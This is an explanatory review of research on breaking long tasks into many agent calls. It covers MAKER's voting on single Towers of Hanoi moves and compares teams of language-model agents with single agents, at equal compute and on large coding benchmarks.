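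An agent with a 1% error rate per move makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Its chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle without an error is about one in 10^4,577. Researchers at Apple had already used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), those models solved small versions perfectly and failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

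Knowing the method does not prevent this. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a ten-disk puzzle, giving them an explicit rule for every move and numbering the disks in random order so that they could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

### One move per call

MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next copy. No copy receives any moves before the previous one, so the text each copy reads does not grow.

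The strategy has two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the copy moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Repeating these rules solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, so a copy never has to plan.

### Voting until one answer is ahead

Several copies answer the same question separately, and MAKER accepts the first answer that is *k* votes ahead of every other. Easy steps need only *k* votes, while disputed steps need more.

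Let *p* be the probability that one vote is right, and suppose that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that puts the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that puts the wrong answer *k* ahead. The mirror image has *k* fewer right votes and *k* more wrong ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

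$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. The results for 1,048,575 moves at *p* = 0.99 are as follows.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a move goes wrong | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
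| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three raises the number of votes per move from about 3.1 to 4.1. This takes a third more compute and raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. Each additional vote of lead cuts the error rate by a factor of 99, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of a perfect run.

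Voting is this cheap only because each agent chooses just one move. Votes count as the same answer only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. Under the cost formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, a 95% chance of a perfect run at *p* = 0.99 is about 17,000 times as expensive with 1,000 moves per agent as with one.

The copies add reliability but little speed. Each move depends on the position left by the previous one, so only the votes on a single move can run at the same time. When Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates, they could run thousands of moves at once because they already knew every correct position, which someone with a new problem would not know.

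### Discarding malformed answers

The formula assumes that errors are independent. MAKER tries to make them more independent by throwing away suspicious answers and asking again, which Meyerson and colleagues call *red-flagging*. It rejects answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

Long answers were a sign of confusion. In one, the copy decided it could move a disk from under another, found three "legal" moves where the strategy should have left only one, and reasoned in circles until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter answers.

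Because long answers were rare, discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced correlated errors. Meyerson and colleagues expected that, if errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when they accepted long answers and used software to repair badly formatted answers, and less often when they discarded both kinds.

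An earlier check found no shared errors, but it was too small to rule them out. Two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves each had only about 22 errors. Even if a move that failed in one run had a 10% chance of failing in the other, the two runs would show no overlap about one time in ten.

One move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some copies mistook the first disk listed for the top one. These copies all chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and its lead grew when Meyerson and colleagues collected more votes.

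### Which models were cheapest

Before the full run, the researchers measured how often each model got a single move wrong. They then calculated the lead it would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run and the cost. These are the projections in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
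| gpt-4.1-mini, low randomness | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, normal randomness | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen-3 | 23% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none suffices | none |

The cheapest model was gpt-oss-20B, an open model, but Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle on gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable for millions of calls. The $3,500 is a projection, not the final bill. At an error rate of 0.22%, the formula gives about a 99% chance of a perfect run with a lead of three, so the theory predicted the success.

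### An alternative to better models?

Meyerson and colleagues present extreme decomposition as another way to scale AI, "instead of relying on continual improvement" of the underlying models. Part of this claim holds up. Without voting, even o3-mini, the most accurate model they tested, would make nearly 1,900 mistakes in a million moves. A single copy would need an error rate below one in 20 million per move for a 95% chance of a perfect run. Voting closed that gap with a few extra calls per move.

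In the cost table, gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per output token as gpt-4.1-mini, but its projected cost for the whole task is 12 times as high because it makes so many more mistakes. Llama-3.2-3B got every sampled move wrong, and no number of copies could solve the puzzle. Decomposition made up for limited skill only in models that were already good at the individual step.

MAKER's result compares many copies of a small model with stronger models working alone, so it bears directly on whether more agents can make up for less skill. MAKER had more resources, making more than three million calls while each stronger model had to produce the whole solution by itself. Neither side could use tools, which matters because a program of a few lines solves the puzzle with very little computation. Other researchers have reported that the same models that fail to list the moves can write that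 program, as an expert would. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to study how reliably models perform over very long runs.

The puzzle is also unusually strict, because one wrong move ruins the result, as one failed part does in economists' "O-ring" model of production. Many real jobs are easier in this respect, because a few mistakes are acceptable or can be fixed later.

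### When most copies make the same mistake

MAKER needs the right answer to be the most common one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this condition on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of 2*n* + 1 cells holds *n* red checkers, an empty cell and *n* blue checkers, and the player has to swap the two colours. Checkers only move forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The swap takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for *n* = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the full strategy and each call made one move.

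On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any step. On Checkers Jumping it got most steps right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting could not fix those steps, because it favours the most common answer. If 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a lead of three votes is required and under 2% with a lead of ten. One such step is enough to fail the puzzle, however good the model is at the others. With one move per call, o4-mini could not reliably solve Checkers Jumping with more than 11 checkers of each colour, even with voting, though that puzzle takes thousands of times fewer moves than the one MAKER solved.

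Pushkin and Abbé got further by giving each copy more to do. Copies first vote on a single move. If they disagree, new copies each predict the next eight moves, starting from the current position or the one before it, and the system uses those predictions to vote on the current move. This method solved the puzzle at *n* = 13 in 76% of runs and used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves. A copy that looked several moves ahead could avoid mistakes that it made on the isolated move, so splitting the work into the smallest possible pieces was not the best choice here.

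The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAKER because it left out red-flagging. o4-mini typically dropped one checker while copying a long row of the same colour, which made the board too short. MAKER's software rejected any position that did not list each of the twenty disks exactly once. A similar rule for checkers would discard the short boards and might fix many of the hard steps. But someone has to know what a valid position looks like to write such a rule, so part of MAKER's success came from a simple validity check that people had supplied. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites MAKER as an example of how checking each step keeps errors from building up over a long chain. It also notes that MAKER's votes are repeated random samples, not logical checks.

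The hard steps differed between models, so a team of different models might get past steps where copies of one model get stuck. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but did not try it. Their result also weakens the case for similar systems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which also splits tasks and votes on the parts, assumes that each copy is wrong less than half the time and that wrong copies do not settle on the same answer. The hard steps in Checkers Jumping violate both assumptions.

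### Who supplies the steps

Both puzzles came with the steps already defined and the strategy written into every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues separate *insight* (finding a plan) from *execution* (following it), and they tested only execution. Cognizant likewise describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers point out that models asked to solve Towers of Hanoi without a strategy most often suggest this one. Supplying it was therefore little help here, since the puzzle is famous and its solution well known, but this is little evidence that models could find a plan for a problem nobody has solved.

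The puzzle also needs very little planning for its length, because one two-sentence rule covers a million moves. A large program or research project requires many different decisions, and working out the steps may be most of the job. If an expert has to write that plan, the expert is still doing the part that requires skill.

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to have agents work out the steps themselves, using multiplication. Some copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones. Other copies voted on the proposals, because plans rarely match word for word and so identical answers can't simply be counted. The system split each part again, up to five levels deep, then solved the smallest parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers about 95% of the time,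 beating a single copy on both. But the single copy used far less compute, since the system worked on up to dozens of parts and sampled several answers for each. Multiplication also has a standard breakdown into steps that children learn in school.

Meyerson and colleagues write that a general version would have to handle an unknown number of steps, steps of different kinds and difficulty, and plans that agree in substance but differ in wording. Voting on plans may also run into the problem Amir and colleagues found in human crowds, because a model too weak to find a good plan may be too weak to recognize one.

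*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes Minitap, a system that operates apps on an Android phone and, according to its developers, completes every task in the AndroidWorld benchmark. Its five agents have separate roles, including a planner that breaks each request into parts and an executor that acts on the phone. Minitap goes beyond what MAKER showed because it is not given the steps in advance. However, its agents have different jobs rather than being identical copies, and phone tasks are much shorter than a million steps. Minitap also has a way to recover from errors, whereas MAKER cannot undo a wrong move once the vote has accepted it.

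## Agent teams against single agents at equal compute

MAKER used far more compute than the stronger models it was compared with. Many comparisons between teams and single agents have the same problem, because every member of a team reads the task, thinks about it and writes messages that the others then read. This can make a team look better than it is. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem and a team of three copies has a 50% chance. With a checker that recognizes right answers, three independent attempts by the single agent would succeed 66% of the time, so the team uses its compute poorly. Without a checker, the single agent could spend the extra tokens thinking longer.

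Equal-compute tests usually limit the tokens or turns each side can use (a turn is one round of thinking and acting). Neither side has to reach the limit, so how much each one used also matters.

### Six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an *independent* team, three copies work separately and software joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The second kind has a lead and workers. In the third, three agents debate as equals, and the fourth has a lead and workers who also message one another. The study covered six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. The table gives average success rates across the models.

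| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Lead and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams with a lead and workers did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, the largest gain, while independent teams did 70.0% worse on crafting, the largest loss. Debating teams did slightly better than single agents, scoring 35% on web research and 66% on office work. Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, using a team made almost no difference.

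The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. On a financial question, a single agent searched one source after another and ran out of turns before it had looked widely enough. In a team, one worker read the news and regulatory announcements, another searched company filings, a third studied the effects on operations, and the lead combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted. A team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third worker did necessary work, and messages between the workers used up turns.

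Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their other figures do not fit this. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a lead with workers took about 28. Their success rates were almost equal (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams' losses are therefore stronger evidence against teams, because they occurred despite the extra compute. Some of the gain on financial analysis may have come from that extra compute.

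### How far the pattern predicts new cases

A statistical model fitted to the 260 results to predict when a team would help suggests that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since a team then has less to gain and still has to coordinate. The software and Minecraft results fit this threshold, but the command-line and office work results do not. On command-line jobs, a lead and workers did worse than a single agent even though single agents succeeded only 34% of the time. In office work, debate helped slightly even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

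The threshold depends on a term in the model that links the single agent's score to the number of agents. That term was statistically significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after the researchers accounted for similarity among results from the same set of tasks (p = 0.105). The term for the single agent's score on its own remained significant, and they present this as confirmation of the threshold. But its positive coefficient shows only that teams score higher where single agents score higher, not that extra agents stop helping.

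Chance could also produce some of the pattern. The software and command-line tests used 20 tasks each, so any one score could be off by about 20 percentage points. When a single agent scores high by luck, the team compared with it looks worse.

The model explained about 37% of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version, which used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360. The full model picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for a version based on ability alone. But on web research with three newer AI models, it predicted each time that a lead with communicating workers would do best, scoring 56%. That arrangement scored between 39% and 44%, and other teams beat it every time.

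The study's two error amplification figures can easily mislead. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a lead who checked the workers' results amplified them 4.4 times. They estimated these factors from the tokens in the agents' logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. Task failure rates differed far less. Single agents failed 53% of the time and independent teams 63%, or 1.2 times as often, while teams with a lead failed about as often as single agents. The factor of 17.2 is also hard to interpret because the independent agents never communicated and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them. When the researchers included other measures of coordination in their statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

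### One chain of reasoning or several

The Minecraft example suggests that a team does badly when each step depends on the one before. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, give a theoretical reason for this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. The messages are made from *C*, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does. In the notation of information theory, where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another,

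$$I(Y;C)\ \geq\ I(Y;M).$$

By the *data processing inequality*, the summaries that agents pass to each other can lose information but cannot add any. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as any team, because it could write the same messages to itself and decide in the same way.

The argument assumes an agent that makes perfect use of everything it sees. It also ignores the computation that reasoning requires. The statement of a mathematical problem already determines the answer, for example, and the hard part is computing it. A team could therefore still outperform a single agent by reasoning better with less information. Tran and Kiela note that real models often overlook or confuse details in long texts, and predict that teams will catch up when this gets bad enough.

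They tested the theory on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding where the founder of a company was born. Four models, from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered two sets of questions alone and in five kinds of team. Every arrangement had the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The table shows average accuracy for three of the teams. In the *sequential* team, a planner splits the question into steps that workers do in order. In the *ensemble*, several workers answer separately and a judge chooses one.

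| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent scored higher at token limits of 500 and above, but by less than one point at the highest limit. The ensemble benefited most from a larger budget, because splitting a small budget leaves each worker too few tokens for its reasoning.

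The teams probably led at 100 tokens because the limit was loosely enforced. A sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents scored 65.4% on one set of questions with a limit of 100 tokens and 69.1% with 10,000, so the lower limit can hardly have restricted it. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's limits were unreliable and that a team, which calls the model several times, wrote more visible reasoning under the same limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much in a sequential team as alone, but still did worse.

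Researchers damaged the text that Qwen3 read to test when teams catch up with a single agent. When they replaced 30% of it with random words, the single agent stayed ahead. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Replacing words with a mask symbol gave a similar result. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept at least a small lead even with the most damage. Teams therefore seem to help when a single agent can no longer tell good information from bad.

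The two approaches also failed on different questions. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both alone and in the sequential team, 124 only alone and 72 only in the team. A perfect checker choosing between the two answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning, but a weak final step left it out of the final answer.

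### Adding more copies

Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have little left for their own reasoning.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared teams with assigned jobs to teams that chose their own in the programming experiment they used to test Amdahl's law. With jobs assigned in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent. Teams that chose their own jobs worked at only 0.88 times the speed of one agent. They sometimes started jobs before the work they depended on was ready, and their programs failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. One advantage of letting agents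 choose was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

Teams often used more tokens without finishing much faster. On jobs where most steps depended on one another, teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. When agents chose their own work, larger teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, measured accuracy instead of speed. One to eight copies of a model discussed exam questions for three rounds. Each copy had its own personality and expertise and read everything the others had written, and the first copy then gave the final answer. With models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as copies were added. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gained nothing from teamwork,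 which is discouraging for using many weak agents.

The amount of reading grows much faster than the team. Over three rounds, two copies write six messages and read earlier ones 15 times in total, while eight copies write 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times. To test whether longer texts caused the fall in accuracy, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that teams of every size read the same amount. Accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew. In algebra, for example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

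These percentages come from 17 questions, each asked three times, so the rise from two copies to four is six more correct answers out of 51. The pattern also varied by subject. On logical reasoning, eight copies of Llama 3.1 70B scored about 27 percentage points lower than one, while in philosophy accuracy fell and then partly recovered. The best team size in this experiment is therefore a poor guide for other tasks. But the study does show that a capable model can do worse when it discusses a question with copies of itself than when it works alone, even with many times the compute.

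### Weaker teams against stronger models

Most of these results compare a team with one copy of the same model. Kim and colleagues also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. A debating team of one GPT-5 and two copies of the much weaker GPT-5 nano scored 51%, about the same as the 50% for an all-GPT-5 debating team. In teams with a lead and workers, the mixed teams did much worse than the all-GPT-5 team. GPT-5 leading nano workers scored 19% and nano leading GPT-5 workers scored 21%, compared with 34% for all GPT-5. The researchers attribute most of the debating teams' success to the stronger member. These comparisons are with teams of strong agents, so they don't show whether any of the mixtures would beat a single GPT-5 working alone.

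*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can organize weaker ones. The lead model divides up a task and chooses workers from a pool of six cheaper models, but cannot use tools or solve the task itself. The benchmark covers eight kinds of task, including understanding long collections of documents, finding the cause of a computer failure and searching the web.

| Arrangement | Average score |
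|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 leading workers from the pool | 50.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 leading workers from the pool | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-30B leading workers from the pool | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 mini alone (the best model in the pool) | 24.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 23.8 |

The same pool of workers scored twice as high under the best lead agent as under the weakest. Claude Haiku 4.5, a member of the pool, did better leading a team than working alone. Its largest gain was on collections of more than 24 documents, where it scored 40.4 with a team and 16.1 alone. These collections average more than 200,000 tokens, so the result fits Tran and Kiela's prediction that teams help when one agent has trouble using everything it reads. Haiku did better alone on two of the eight tasks, including downloading lists of files.

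Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so it is unclear whether weak workers with a strong lead outperform the strong model by itself. They also did not equalize costs. Leads found it hardest to combine the workers' results, and weaker leads struggled with this most, which limits how far a team of only weak agents can get.

A closer test comes from web research. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Ling-3-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, to give search jobs to copies of itself. Each worker searches separately and sends back a short report, so the lead agent doesn't have to read every page. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of factual questions that take long searches to answer. Every model used the same software and had the same budget limit.

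| Model | Parameters | Alone | With workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3-Flash, before training | 124 billion | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Ling-3-Flash, after training | 124 billion | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 63.2% | 72.3% |

The trained team beat every larger model working alone, including DeepSeek V4 Pro by six points. This is direct evidence that copies of a smaller model can together beat a much larger one. But training had already raised a single copy to within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the team's members were hardly mediocre at this task. The untrained model was closer to mediocre, and its team scored nine points below DeepSeek V4 Pro alone. When DeepSeek V4 Pro also had workers, it outscored the trained team.

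The small model probably took much less compute to run. It uses about 5 billion of its parameters at a time, compared with 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the two used a similar number of tokens per question when they had workers. Wu and colleagues do not report token counts for the models working alone, so the small team and the single large model are known only to have had the same limit.

When a team gets the right answer, ordinary training rewards every member, including a worker whose report was wrong. Wu and colleagues instead had a judge label each report helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports were not penalized when the team failed, and harmful ones were not rewarded when it succeeded. This method reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 71.0% when everyone was rewarded equally. Most of the improvement over the original model came from an earlier stage, training on example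 runs, which brought the team to 72.5%. The later training with labeled reports mainly made the team more efficient, cutting the steps in its longest chain of work by 40%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge and had the correct answers, so the small model's training relied on a stronger model as well as its own practice. The approach carried over to other tests, but less completely. When both models had workers, DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over Ling-3-Flash fell from 17 points to 2 on BrowseComp. On DeepSearchQA, where a team must find a full set of items and loses marks for each one it misses, the lead fell only from 13 points to 7.

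## Building large programs with up to 1,024 agents

The parts of a program have to work together, unlike the separate reports that search agents can return. ProgramBench, a benchmark published in 2026, tests whether agents can build whole programs. An agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes video and sound, and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The agent has no internet access and may not decompile the original.

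Hidden tests then run the new program and compare its output with the original's. The agents can partly check their own work by running both programs on the same input and looking for differences, but they must think of the inputs themselves. Almost no run on the harder programs passes every test, so papers such as *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) report the share of tests passed.

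### Up to 1,024 agents without a lead

In Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, researchers at Microsoft tested how far a team can grow if no agent is in charge. They argue that a lead limits the size of a team, because one agent can only manage so many workers and combine so many results. Every Agensh agent gets the same instructions and repeats the same steps:

1. It reads the goal, the current code and what the other agents have reported.
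2. It chooses a piece of work and posts a claim on a shared board. If two claims overlap, the agents settle it by direct message.
3. It writes the code in a private copy.
4. It runs the original and its own version on the same inputs and fixes the differences.
5. It merges its code into the shared version. If the merge fails, it takes in the latest shared code, checks its work again and retries.

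The board also holds short notes on confirmed facts and failed ideas, so other agents don't have to repeat the work.

Zhan and colleagues tried this on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, using copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agents and giving each run six hours. They also ran 1,024 agents on one of the five, the document converter pandoc. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of agents added.

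| Task | Agents | Tests passed | Gain per added agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hardest | 1 to 8 | 19.31% to 20.68% | 0.20 |
| Five hardest | 8 to 32 | 20.68% to 26.52% | 0.24 |
| Five hardest | 32 to 128 | 26.52% to 28.78% | 0.02 |
| Pandoc | 1 to 128 | 33.89% to 50.94% | 0.13 |
| Pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 50.94% to 55.06% | 0.005 |

On pandoc, going from 128 to 1,024 agents helped about a thirtieth as much per added agent as going from one to 128 did. Even 128 agents failed more than 70% of the tests on the five hardest programs.

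Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, the team of 128 had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour. The team of 32 took an hour and the team of eight took an hour and a half, while the single agent had not reached 30% after two hours.

The teams had the same amount of time as the single agent but more compute. Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. This gave the 1,024 agents up to about 4,800 hours of combined working time, compared with 700 for the team of 128 and six for the single agent. The paper gives no costs or token counts, so it cannot show whether a single agent could have used the extra compute equally well. It also compares many copies of a model with a single copy, not with a stronger model. The researchers also did not run 128 agents separately and keep the program that best matched the original,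 which would have shown how much cooperation added.

According to their logs, the agents cooperated in ways that the instructions had not spelled out. In the team of 32, several agents had approved a change to the PHP program when another found an input on which it failed. They withdrew their approval, the author fixed the problem, and they reviewed the change again. In the team of 1,024, some agents specialized in merging. An agent with finished code would ask several of them for help and give the job to the first to reply.

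### Cheap workers under a skilled lead

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of cheap agents working under a skilled lead. The researchers, mostly at the AI company Cohere, used three versions of GPT-5.6, which from strongest to weakest are Sol, Terra and Luna. Luna costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol. They ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks three times in most arrangements and scored each program from 0 to 1 on the hidden tests.

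They divided the work into planning, writing the code and checking it. Planning mostly consists of running the original program to find out what it does. In each arrangement, the lead could use workers for only one stage or for all three, and it did the rest itself. The single agent in this table had instructions to go through the same three stages alone.

| Arrangement | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
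| Sol alone | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Sol lead, Sol planners | 0.636 | $1.24 |
| Sol lead, Luna planners | 0.605 | $0.50 |
| Sol lead, Luna checkers | 0.581 | $0.48 |
| Sol lead, Luna coders | 0.563 | $0.45 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers at all stages | 0.581 | $0.72 |

A team with Luna planners and Sol coders achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain over Sol working alone, for 13.9% of the added cost. With Luna coders, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more. The useful arrangement resembles Brooks's surgical team, in which the most able member writes the code and the others support that work.

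The logs help explain the difference. The researchers gave a Sol lead between 2 and 16 Luna workers. Each planner ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so more planners meant more information for the lead. Each coder ran it only about once. As the number of coders grew from 2 to 16, the average length of a coder's instructions fell from 1,400 to 400 characters, and the share of edits made by Luna rose from 54% to 85%. The lead's final check stayed the same size whether it combined two parts or sixteen. Extra coders therefore moved work to the weaker model without adding information or checks.

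With 16 Luna planners, the team came within 1.4 points (0.014 on this scale) of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. The 70% appears to be measured against the most expensive all-Sol team, which used workers at every stage and cost $2.55 per task. The all-Sol team that used workers only for planning scored slightly higher and cost $1.24, so the saving against that team is closer to 40%. Each fixed-size team was run only once.

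Planning may not be the best use of workers on other tasks. Samway and colleagues also ran agents on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries for which agents receive the file layout and the tests. This left agents little to find out, and workers seemed to help most by writing code. However, the set is small, and Sol already got a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries.

### Teams made only of weaker models

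Results in the study's appendix answer the main question more directly because they compare teams with no strong member to one strong agent. This table shows the highest-scoring arrangement for each kind of team.

| Arrangement | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone, told to plan, write and check | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Sol alone, without that instruction | 0.521 | $0.24 |
| Terra lead, Terra workers | 0.545 | $1.08 |
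| Terra lead, Luna workers | 0.519 | $0.37 |
| Terra alone, told to plan, write and check | 0.471 | $0.16 |
| Luna lead, Luna workers | 0.428 | $0.04 |
| Luna alone, told to plan, write and check | 0.374 | $0.01 |

Teamwork helped both weaker models, but no team of them matched Sol when Sol had the same kind of instructions. The all-Terra team came within about three points of Sol with those instructions, at almost three times the cost. It beat Sol without them by 2.4 points, at more than four times the cost. The instructions alone raised Sol's score by 5.6 points and its cost by only $0.14 per task.

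The all-Luna team scored far lower but cost only about a tenth as much, so about ten attempts by the team would cost the same as one by Sol. Samway and colleagues did not test taking the best of ten attempts, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Two runs of the Luna team on the same task typically differed by about 0.07. If the scores on each task follow a bell curve and a perfect checker picks the best program, the best of ten runs would average about 0.53, still below Sol's 0.577.

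Weaker models were also worse at working together. When the researchers let agents message one another during the work, teams of Sol agents did about the same as before, but teams of Luna agents lost 4 to 7 points. About half of the messages Luna workers tried to send failed, usually because they entered the recipient incorrectly or wrote to an agent that did not exist. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, cost roughly twice as much as one Haiku agent and scored no higher.

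### When the single agent works longer

In Samway and colleagues' study, Sol working alone spent an average of only 2.5 minutes on each program, so a team may have won partly by doing work that the single agent skipped. Lyu and colleagues gave the same model more time to think and ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where a main agent can start *subagents* that report back to it. The main agent decided how to use them, including for writing code. The table shows results for 30 random ProgramBench tasks and 30 from NL2Repo, where each task is to build a Python library from a written description.

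| Arrangement | ProgramBench score | Cost | NL2Repo score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 76.2% | $5.69 | 67.7% | $3.02 |
| Sol with Luna subagents | 74.0% | $6.08 | 65.3% | $5.12 |
| Sol with Sol subagents | 77.4% | $18.32 | 70.6% | $11.56 |

Cheap subagents slightly lowered scores on both benchmarks and raised the cost. Strong subagents raised scores by one to three points but cost three to four times as much. At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat both teams. These gaps are small compared with the random variation between runs, since two runs of the same arrangement on one task differed by about seven points on average.

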